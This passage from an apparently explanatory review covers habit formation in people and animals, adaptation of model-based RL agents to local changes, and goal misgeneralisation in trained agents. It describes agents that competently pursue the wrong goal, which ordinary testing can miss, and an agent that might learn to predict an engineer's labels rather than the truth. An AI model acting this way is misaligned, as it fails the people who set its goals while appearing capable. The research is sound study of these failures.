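Pool and colleagues repeated the snack experiment at several sites, and Gera and colleagues repeated it inside a brain scanner, as in the original. Neither team found an effect of longer training. When they sorted people by how much their behaviour had changed, most people in both training groups had hardly adjusted. Both teams proposed a ceiling effect, one of two competing explanations for the failures to replicate. On this account, the task creates habits so quickly that practice beyond the first day has little further effect.

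Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of these people were acting on purpose. A person who has eaten enough of a snack may still want to take some home, or may keep pressing out of boredom. The equivalent at the fork would be room A's reward dropping from 10 to 7. A planner would still go left, because room B gives only 6. An observer who believed room A had become worthless would mistake this choice for a habit.

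They therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth real money, and after training told participants that collecting gold would now lose them money. Of 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Longer training again did not significantly change how much people adjusted (p = 0.17). This time, though, 71 of the 107 fell into the group that adjusted strongly, including 56% of those who trained for one day and 77% of those who trained for three. This difference is the opposite of what the habit theory predicts and is hard to explain as a ceiling effect.

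People who still rated the devalued reward as relatively pleasant also changed their behaviour less (a correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same relationship in the data from the two snack studies (correlations of 0.20 and 0.28). These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation probably explains only some of the persistence. Switching to money may also have done more than strengthen devaluation. De Wit and colleagues had suggested that explicitly telling people about a change encourages deliberate control, which could override a habit. The 2026 experiment is good evidence against the ceiling explanation for its own task, but it does not show that the students had formed no habits.

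*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments using the other test, with 50, 57 and 147 people. Over three days, participants practised responding to two shapes, one about four times as often as the other. ΔP was 0.6 during training and −0.3 in the test, so someone who pressed every second of a two-minute test block could expect 72 rewards, while someone who did nothing could expect 108.

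In the largest experiment, pressing fell from 91% of the available seconds to 40% for the heavily practised shape and 38% for the other. None of the three experiments found a significant effect of practice. In the first, the effect was close to significant when Molinero and colleagues looked only at each person's first test block (p = 0.06). They designed the largest experiment to check this result, but it did not recur, and the data favoured no effect by 4.5 to 1.

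Some people did keep pressing, but they tended to be those who still believed that pressing helped. Their behaviour was sensible given that false belief. This study and the one with gold bars therefore suggest that researchers should check what each person wants and believes before calling persistent behaviour a habit.

### Too little practice, or too much time to think

Three days may be too short for a habit to form. Molinero and colleagues doubt this, because people's response rates levelled off after only three blocks and an earlier study found little increase in habits between a few days and several weeks of practice. But they accept that people may differ widely in how much practice they need. A steady response rate is also an imperfect sign that a habit has finished forming. The experiments cannot rule out habits that take months or years to develop, such as a commuter's usual route.

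People may also form habits but suppress them when they have time. Molinero and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised one set of responses and then had to learn a partly different set. They made more habitual errors when they had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare a response, but not when they had longer. In an experiment by Luque and colleagues, three days of practice made it harder for people to switch responses within half a second, but not when they had four seconds.

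In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) also put people under time pressure. Participants learned which vehicles carried ice creams worth collecting, and then some of the ice creams changed in value. People made more mistakes when a change required a different response from the one they had learned. In the first experiment, some vehicles appeared three times as often as others during training. This extra practice made responses feel more automatic but did not make people less flexible.

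Stopping a response also differs from replacing it with another, and in most of the human tests the correct reaction to the change was to do nothing. Molinero and colleagues cite work by Du and Haith suggesting that people can easily control whether they respond at all, and that this decision may need very extensive practice to become habitual, if it ever does.

Learned responses can interfere when people have little time to think, but there is no reliable evidence that a few days' practice makes people insensitive to an outcome when they have time to consider it.

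### An experiment that could settle the question

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary both practice and thinking time in the same experiment, and confirm for each person that devaluation had worked. They could train people for one day, three days or several weeks to press one key for one reward on an interval schedule. The reward could be a drink delivered directly into the mouth, so that nobody can save it for later. After devaluing the drink, the researchers would ask each person how much they wanted it and which key produced it, and exclude anyone who still wanted it or did not know the key.

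The test would run without rewards. On some trials people would have less than half a second to respond, and on others several seconds. Sometimes the correct response would be to do nothing, and sometimes to press a different key. Molinero and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 62 people per group to detect an effect as large as the hint in their first experiment, so this study would need at least that many. The explanations predict different results:

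- If practice makes people insensitive to outcomes, errors will rise with training even when people have several seconds.
- If people form habits but can suppress them, errors will rise with training only when time is short.
- If one day is enough to reach the ceiling, errors will be common in every group, even with several seconds to respond.
- If earlier signs of habit came only from weak devaluation, errors will be rare in every group when people have time, and more training will not increase them when time is short.

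## Does planning help when the model was learned before the change?

Suppressing one brain region made well-trained rats sensitive to devaluation again, so they must have already had the knowledge to choose well but not used it. An artificial agent can also fail to use what it knows. After a change, its world model helps only if the agent corrects the model and then consults it. Researchers can check both steps more directly in a network than in a rat because they can read and alter what the network stores. Such studies have also made the distinction between agents that cache and agents that plan less clear.

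### Plans in an agent with no built-in model

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game from reward over 250 million moves. The agent's designers gave it a memory laid out like the 8 × 8 board and three rounds of internal computation before each move, but no world model or search procedure.

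Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would keep track of the direction from which it would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. For either, the answer could also be "never". They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read these answers from the 32 numbers that each layer of the network holds for a square. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the information about future moves came from the network. When the probes' answers were drawn on the board, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the agent started with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

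A network could hold such routes without using them. To test whether this network used them, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented "never" along the short path and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent solved 90% to 99% of the first set by taking the long path, and 56% to 81% of the second set by moving the box along its long path. With random alterations of similar size, the rates were 28% to 34% and 4% to 32%.

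The routes also became better predictions of what the agent went on to do when the researchers made it stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. Among copies of the agent saved early in training, those with clearer routes solved more additional levels when given this extra computation.

This is stronger evidence of planning than the theorems on world models, which show only that a capable agent's choices encode a model. It also means that "model-free" training does not guarantee a caching agent. However, the Sokoban agent can see the whole board. It formed sensible plans in some levels where walls appeared or disappeared, but it could see each new wall, so it had no old map to correct. An agent at the fork cannot see into the rooms and has to rely on what it has stored.

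### The Local Change Adaptation test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test for agents that must rely on stored knowledge. They called it Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA, and based it on experiments with animals and people. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but cannot leave until the episode ends. The test has three phases:

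1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent starts in many different places and trains until it has learned to head for T1 from most of them.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. Every episode now starts inside the zone around T1, so the agent can discover the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent again starts in many different places. T1 still pays 1, so from most of them T2 is now the better goal.

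This is the fork with a drop in room A's reward, so a planner should head for T2 as soon as phase 3 begins, whereas a caching agent has to relearn the route. The score is

regret = Σ(1 − fᵢ) × Δ

where fᵢ is the share of test runs that reach T2 at the ith check and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. If an agent never reached T2 during the first 2,000 steps and always reached it afterwards, its regret would be 2,000.

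In a small grid world, an agent that learned a model and searched it thoroughly had zero regret. It still had zero regret with a tenth of the learning rate, because it had time to learn an accurate model in the first two phases. Sarsa, a standard model-free algorithm, had a regret of 14,920.

The researchers then tested MuZero, a 2019 system that plans with a learned model and had set records on Atari games. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to climb a hill. MuZero's regret was 2,240 at its best setting and up to 6,120 at others, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a caching agent. MuZero therefore adapted faster than Sarsa but still needed retraining that a good planner would not. Doubling the amount of search made little difference.

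In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) made the test stricter. They argued that most agents can relearn in phase 3, whether or not they plan. They therefore paused learning at intervals during phase 2 and tested the agent from starting points throughout the environment. An agent passed if it came close to the best possible reward in both phase 1 and phase 2.

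They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models from images, on a task with a simulated two-jointed arm and two targets. PlaNet uses its model to plan each time it chooses an action, while DreamerV2 uses its model in the background to train a policy. Both did well in phase 1 and failed in phase 2, so online planning was not enough for PlaNet to adapt. All three systems date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are of little use for predicting how well current agents would do. The reasons they failed are more useful, because the same problems could affect any agent that learns its model from stored experience.

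### Why the models did not help

Some agents fail because their planning depends on stored values. To save computation, a planner may look only a few steps ahead and then use a stored value for the state it reaches. Wan and colleagues compared two grid-world agents that learned the same kind of model and updated one stored value per step. The first agent updated the value of a random state, and the second updated the value of its current state. They did equally well in phase 1, but only the first adapted in phase 2. The second stayed in the zone around T1 throughout phase 2, so its values for states elsewhere didn't change. Wan and colleagues believe this partly explains MuZero's result.

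A model can also have the old policy built into it. Where an action leads in two steps depends on what the agent does in the second step. If the model was learned while the agent was heading for T1, its predictions will reflect an agent that continues towards T1. Van Seijen and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a model that predicted one step ahead with one that predicted five. When the agents learned the second task from scratch, the five-step model had the lower regret, at 34,510 against 42,980. After LoCA's first two phases, the five-step model's regret was 34,770 and the one-step model's was 1,680. Performance on a single unchanging task is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent will handle change.

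Planning with a partly corrected model can be worse than following an outdated policy. In phase 2 of the grid world, Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1, whereas the planners with stale values or a policy-bound model mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 had a different problem, with their models' training data. Both keep past experience in a replay buffer and retrain their models on random samples from it. When phase 2 begins, a large buffer is full of episodes in which the reward at T1 was 4. In a later experiment, DreamerV2 with a large buffer still estimated the reward at T1 to be about 2.5 by the end of phase 2. The true reward was 1, and any estimate above 2 makes T1 look better than T2.

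Emptying the buffer did not solve this. The new experience all came from the zone around T1, so DreamerV2 learned the correct reward there but lost its reward predictions for everywhere else, including T2, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A large buffer keeps outdated information about the area that changed, while a small one loses correct information about the rest of the environment. Wan and colleagues avoided the problem with a simpler, linear model, in which learning about one state affects few others. That agent came close to the best possible reward in phase 2. A neural-network version failed at every buffer size they tried.

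### Correcting the model in the right place

The obvious fix is to discard old data only from the part of the environment where new data are arriving. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) does this by first training a network to estimate how close two states are, measured by the number of actions between them. When a new experience arrives, the agent counts the stored experiences that started in nearby states. If there are already enough, it deletes the oldest.

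With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna-Q all passed the test. DreamerV2's estimate for T1 fell to about 1, and it retained what it had learned about T2. In Mountain Car, the buffer held only about 30,000 experiences. The best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million, and the agent using it still failed.

The method relies on the distances between states staying the same, because the agent learns them at the start and never revises them. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested it only on changes in reward, and they acknowledge that the agent would have to keep relearning distances if transitions changed. For example, if a wall closed a doorway, two neighbouring states could become far apart.

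Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided up the model as well as the data. Their agent groups states by reward, which in these tasks gives one group for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. When it receives a reward unlike any it has seen in a group, it deletes that group's old data and retrains only that part of the model. The agent adapted much faster than one with local forgetting. Keeping three complete models took three times the memory and computing time of an ordinary agent. A version with one shared model and three separate reward predictors also adapted quickly, and needed only about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent.

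Alver and colleagues also tried a harder version in which rewards were noisy and the zone around T1 became slippery in phase 2, so that movements failed with probability 0.2. They report a similar pattern of results. However, T1's reward also fell, which was enough to make T2 the better goal, so the results don't show that the method can adapt to transition changes. The shared-model version succeeded even though it could not have learned that the floor was slippery, since it updated only one reward predictor after the change.

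A third repair changes how often the agent retrains on each experience. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) give experience i the priority

pᵢ = cβᵛ + (|Lᵢ| + ε)^α

where v is the number of times the agent has already replayed it, Lᵢ is the model's error on it, and the other symbols are constants. The agent therefore concentrates on experiences that are new or that its model predicts badly. With their settings (c = 10,000 and β = 0.7), the first term falls by 30% with each replay, from 10,000 to about 280 after ten.

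An exploring version of DreamerV2 spent 500,000 steps in an empty arena before a ball was added. It then took about ten times as long to start interacting with the ball as it did when the ball was there from the beginning. Animals, by contrast, investigate a new object faster if they already know the place without it. With curious replay, the agent started interacting with the ball more than six times faster.

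In another experiment, Kauvar and colleagues restricted how simulated bodies could move and lifted the restrictions after 500,000 steps. After another 250,000 steps, DreamerV2 averaged 508 with curious replay and 121 without it. Lifting the restrictions changed the transitions in a way that made better results possible, and an agent can easily overlook this kind of change. But the agent kept practising after the restrictions ended, so the experiment measured how fast it relearned. It did not test whether what an agent learned in one place could change its choice in another.

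Curious replay also raised the score of DreamerV3, a later version, from 14.5 to 19.4 in Crafter, a survival game where each new tool opens up further options and people score around 50. Kauvar and colleagues say they did not design the method for changes in reward like those in the LoCA test.

### The successor representation

The successor representation offers a way to respond to some changes at once without a full search. It stores which states the agent can expect to visit, and keeps this separate from what those states pay. *Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. Let r be the list of rewards in each state, and let T hold the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the agent's current policy. The values of all the states are then

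V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves r unchanged. Each row of M belongs to one starting state and lists how many times the agent can expect to visit every other state from there, with later visits counting for less. The agent learns M from experience. To value a state, it multiplies each entry in the row by the reward in that state and adds up the results.

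We can give each turn at the fork its own row and ignore discounting. The row for left contains one visit each to corridor 1 and room A, and the row for right contains one visit each to corridor 2 and room B. Only the rooms give reward, so left is worth 1 × 10 = 10 and right is worth 1 × 6 = 6.

If we now empty room A and place the agent directly in it, the agent changes room A's entry in r from 10 to 0. At the fork, going left is then worth 1 × 0 = 0, so the agent turns right on its first attempt, as the planner did.

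In the next case, room A has its reward back, but the corridors' destinations are swapped. The agent walks each corridor to the end until it has learned where both lead. This corrects the rows for the two corridors but not the row for left, because the agent has not turned left since the swap. That row still predicts a visit to room A, so the agent turns left and ends up in room B. Without exploration it never switches, for the same reason as the caching agent.

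M also depends on the agent's habits. Suppose corridor 2 has a second exit, to room C, but the agent has always gone on to room B because room C was empty. M's row for right then gives room B a weight of 1 and room C a weight of 0. If someone shows the agent a reward of 20 in room C, it still values right at 1 × 6 + 0 × 20 = 6 and turns left. Psychologists call this test policy revaluation, because the agent would have to change what it does further along the route. An agent could instead store the visits it would make if it chose at random. Rooms B and C would then each have a weight of 0.5, so the agent would value right at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 13 and turn right.

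| What the agent stores | Room A falls to 0 | The corridors swap | Room C rises to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | left (wrong) | left (wrong) | left (wrong) |
| Expected visits under its usual policy | right (correct) | left (wrong) | left (wrong) |
| Expected visits under random choices | right (correct) | left (wrong) | right (correct) |
| A full model that it searches | right (correct) | right (correct) | right (correct) |

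Russek and colleagues propose two ways to fix the failure on transition changes. The agent can recompute M from single steps when it chooses, which requires much of the computation that planning does. Or it can replay old experience between choices. In the swapped maze, the agent still remembers correctly that left leads to corridor 1. Replaying that step lets it copy some of corridor 1's corrected row into the row for left, and it can do the same for right. If each replay closes a tenth of the remaining gap, seven replays of each turn are enough to make right look better, without any new trips through the maze.

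### How people respond to the two kinds of change

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in people. They used the task with two sequences of three stimuli, in which either the rewards or the third stimuli change places. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants did well above chance after both kinds of change but far from perfectly, and slightly better when the rewards had changed. Pure caching would fail after both changes, pure planning would succeed after both, and a simple mixture of the two would not easily explain why participants did better after one than the other. The researchers therefore proposed that people combine planning with a successor representation.

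Another possible explanation is that people plan properly but learn a new reward faster than a new route. Policy revaluation can help to tell the two explanations apart, because it changes only a reward, but an agent that stores expected visits under its usual policy still fails.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 520 people that included this test. Participants learned which of four paths through a set of ten states gave the largest reward. Some looked for cash in a virtual apartment, and others collected drinks in a virtual bar. They then spent nine trials in the later part of the environment, where either a large new reward had appeared or the routes had changed. Finally, they chose from the original starting point five times without being shown the rewards for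 their choices.

The clearest comparison comes from 130 low-risk drinkers who did the apartment version. They often switched to the better path after a change in reward, including in the policy revaluation test. After a change in routes, they switched no more often than in a control condition where the best path stayed the same (p = 0.86).

People's success at policy revaluation is evidence against the ordinary successor representation. Two explanations remained, planning with slow learning about routes and a successor representation based on random choices. Musial and colleagues favour the second. A version that tracked only a few important states fitted people's choices somewhat better than the planner did (141.3 against 148.3, where lower is better). Adding some caching improved the fit to 129.3. People also chose faster after route changes (529 milliseconds) than after reward changes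 in the ordinary and policy tests (576 and 596 milliseconds), which would be odd if they were working through the new routes.

The evidence is still weak, because the researchers devised these models after seeing that their original ones did not fit. They accept that they cannot rule out the planner with their data. The task may also have made route changes harder to learn. In the reward conditions, participants had to notice one large new reward, but in the route condition, the paths from three places had changed. Participants rated at the end how much each first choice would earn, but we cannot tell from those ratings whether someone who chose badly had failed to learn the new routes or had learned them and not used them.

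In the bar version, both low-risk and high-risk drinkers seemed to rely more on cached values. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, high-risk drinkers did not use the successor strategy more than low-risk drinkers. The setting may therefore affect whether people use what they know about a task, even when the task's structure is the same.

### Testing the model and the choice separately

Planning helps after a change if the agent quickly corrects the wrong part of its model without damaging the rest, and then uses the corrected model to choose actions. A failure at any of these steps would produce a low score in phase 2, and the score alone wouldn't show which step failed, so a better test has to examine the model as well as the choice.

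The most informative test would change only the transitions, which the LoCA experiments don't do. Researchers could train a current world-model agent at the fork, then swap where the two corridors lead. New episodes would start inside one corridor or the other, so the agent could learn where each now leads without seeing the fork. The researchers would then pause learning, record what the model predicts for each corridor and each room, and return the agent to the fork. A matched group of agents would face a change in reward instead.

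If the agent turned left, the researchers could replace its learned model with a correct one and let it choose again. If it then turned right, the learned model would be at fault. If it still turned left, the problem would be how the agent uses its model, for example by relying on values left over from before the swap. The researchers should also repeat the test with planning switched off, both at the moment of choice and in the background. The case for planning would be strong if agents with correct predictions for both corridors turned right on their first attempt with planning, but left without it.

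In a similar experiment with people, researchers would ask participants where each corridor now leads, some before they choose and others after, because the question might prompt them to plan. If those who answer correctly still turn left, they are failing to use the map they have learned. If most people who turn left also answer incorrectly, slow learning about routes would be the better explanation of the 2026 results.

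## Do trained agents break down, or competently pursue the old target?

Suppose room A at the fork has become worthless, and a trained robot keeps coming back with nothing. The robot may no longer be able to navigate. For example, if someone has repainted the corridors, its camera images may look nothing like those from training, and it may turn in circles at the entrance. Researchers call this a capability failure. Alternatively, the robot may avoid every obstacle and go straight to room A because training taught it to go there, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Better vision would fix the capability failure, but in the second case it would only help the robot reach room A faster.

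Competence can make a failure worse. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an agent that has lost its skill can only cause accidents. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that failed in both ways. It had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed every episode. During training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it navigated well but followed the partner and kept losing reward, even though it could observe its own past rewards. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 in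 this world, so the competent agent did worse than one with no skill. In other settings, a breakdown could do more harm, for example if a heavy robot falls on someone.

A breakdown is usually obvious, but an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal looks as capable as before. More testing under the training conditions does not reveal the problem, because the right and wrong goals lead to the same behaviour there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example in which an engineer trains an agent with labels that are always correct. The agent might learn to predict the correct label, or to predict the label the engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they behave differently on adversarial code.

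### Atari games made easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested six algorithms on 32 altered versions of 17 Atari games. Four of the algorithms (DQN, C51, i-DQN and MDQN) learn values for actions, while PPO and IMPALA adjust a policy directly. The agents trained on 200 million frames of an ordinary game, more than 900 hours of play at normal speed, and then played the altered versions without further training.

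Earlier tests had often made games harder, so the added difficulty alone could explain a lower score. Blüml and colleagues mostly made the games easier, or changed only the colours, by overwriting values in the game's memory. To check that the changes did not make the games harder, they recruited people online to play 15 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. The analysis included 128 people.

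The table shows typical scores before and after five of the changes.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
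| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring systems, Blüml and colleagues calculated

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M is the player's score in the ordinary game, R is the score of an agent that moves at random, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the altered game. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions, so DQN's change is (5.6 − 39.6) / 39.6, or −86%. For people it is +55%. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms generally lost more. People improved in 13 games, did slightly worse in one (Bank Heist) and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man.

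The comparison with people is less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. The people all played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of their improvement. They were beginners, and in several altered games the agents fell to roughly a beginner's level. IMPALA's average score across all the altered games was still above that of expert players. But after only minutes of practice, most of the people coped with changes that ruined the play of agents with hundreds of hours of experience.

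### How a shortcut produces the drop

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The game moves the opponent's paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Earlier work by members of the same group showed that trained agents use the opponent's paddle to position their own. In the altered game, the opponent's paddle stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. If the ball leaves from near the top of the screen and heads diagonally downwards, an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle will act as if the ball is higher than it is and may miss.

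The altered game is no harder to learn. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), which reports an earlier set of experiments, found that PPO agents trained on the altered game scored 18.1 in it. Agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 in ordinary Pong and −12.6 in the altered game. Common tools for explaining a network's decisions would not have revealed the problem. They highlight the parts of the picture that influence a decision, and in Pong they highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent was tracking the ball. The highlighting shows that the opponent's paddle matters to the agent, but not how the agent uses it.

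Some algorithms depended on the shortcut less than others. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6. Two versions of PPO that received images processed to show only the game's objects fell from 18 and 19, both to 12. Agents given these images generally coped better with colour changes, but most rule changes still hurt their performance.

A large drop in score does not always mean that an agent learned a shortcut. PPO also scored 0 when Delfosse and colleagues trained it on a version of Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts. In the ordinary game, the player can earn points by punching monkeys on the way to rescuing a young kangaroo. Removing the monkeys makes the game safer for a person who understands the rescue, but also removes rewards an agent could find early by trial and error. Blüml and colleagues report that agents trained on the ordinary game prioritized attacking enemies over the rescue.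 These agents may therefore have scored about zero because their target had disappeared, not because they had forgotten how to play.

Pong is also hard to classify. Delfosse and colleagues count its shortcut as goal misgeneralisation because they think the agent has learned to follow the opponent instead of the ball. That description would fit if the agent's paddle still matched the opponent's height in the altered game. If the paddle moved erratically, the agent would have lost its competence. Either behaviour could produce a score of −15, so researchers would also need to record the paddle's movements.

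The pattern has held up in newer tests. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote the games so that researchers can edit the rules, for example by moving the ladders in Kangaroo. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games usually did worse on altered versions, and improvements were rare. PPO can now train for 100 million steps on one graphics processor in under an hour, which makes it much faster to look for shortcuts before anyone relies on an agent.

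### When competence survives the change

Langosco and colleagues say that an agent trained on a reward R shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little of R in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to be optimising a different reward, R′. To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, that a goal-seeking agent produced it or that a fixed rule with no goal did. The agent has misgeneralised if it earns little reward and its path is more probable under the goal-seeking explanation. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability above 99.9% that a goal-seeker produced a path to the goal's old location, and 7% for a path that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

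Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. They count it as capable if a little extra training or a suitable prompt would make it succeed. The condition excludes an agent that goes to the wrong place only because it cannot recognise the right one. Neither definition requires the network to contain an explicit representation of a goal.

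Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is exactly what the designers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where the goal people give a system is an imperfect substitute for what they want.

In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax regret training for cases where such levels are even rarer.

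CoinRun's levels varied in other ways, which taught the agent to get past unfamiliar obstacles but did not help it tell the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation requires varied training, since an agent trained on too little variety tends to memorise moves and then break down. Broader training can therefore turn a capability failure into goal misgeneralisation, unless the variety also separates the intended goal from whatever usually accompanies it.

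The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated the value of each situation during training. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so correcting one would not necessarily have corrected the other.

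An agent in one of Shah and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem even though it never stopped learning. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. It later cleared every tree in most copies of its world, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In versions where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it wiped them out permanently, and continued learning could not undo the damage.

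Shah and colleagues also found an example in Gopher, a language model trained without reinforcement learning. They gave it ten example sums, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask the user for. When they asked it to add 6 and 2, it first asked "What's 6?" and then gave the right answer. It could do the sum, but it behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first.

### Training on one goal and then another

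Training in these experiments had one intended goal, which it left ambiguous. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) investigates what happens when the goal changes during training. Its agents moved through mazes of 8 × 8 squares, which they saw as images. Each maze contained an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other move gave a reward of −0.1. Every episode used a new maze, so the agents had to learn to navigate rather than memorise a route.

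There were 12 possible goals, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent, one for each red or black goal, and trained each copy on its goal for another 3 million steps. This gave 96 agents trained in two stages, and 108 agents in total.

For the tests, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been goals, and each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. Nothing in training determined what an agent should do when it saw two unfamiliar objects, so it might have behaved erratically.

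To find out whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In their model, the probability of choosing object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 more than B and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young estimated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Ignoring near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. (This is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, which also includes agents that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.)

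The agents' first goal still influenced what they pursued after training on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, more so than an agent trained only on the red cross. Across all the two-stage agents, a colour or shape that appeared only in the first goal remained much more attractive than it was to comparable agents whose first goal lacked it.

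Earlier goals also affected what agents learned later. If both goals were red, the second stage made red more attractive but did less to make the new shape attractive, because the agent already had a reason to approach the new object and had less left to learn. When the goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

Shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour did, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, colour had more influence. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Neither result supports a general rule about which feature an agent will adopt as its target.

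### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict each agent's preferences from its training alone. Their method, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. Each object has a list of features, φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else. Its value to the agent is

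v = φ · Sw

where S is a table that controls how strongly each feature affects learning, and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. When the maze contains objects A and B, the predicted probability that the agent reaches A first is

P(A) = e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator allows for the agent reaching neither object.

To simulate a stage of training with a single object in the maze, the method adjusts w to increase

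J = p + τh(p)

where p is the probability of reaching the goal and h(p) measures how uncertain that outcome is. The second term stops the goal's value from rising for ever. The slope of J with respect to p is 1 − τv, so the adjustment stops when v reaches 1/τ. All the changes to w are in the direction Sᵀφ (Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged). If training runs until the adjustment stops, the result is therefore

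w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is the gap between the goal's current value and its final value. If a goal is already attractive, this gap is small and w changes little. The next stage starts from w_new, so old preferences carry over.

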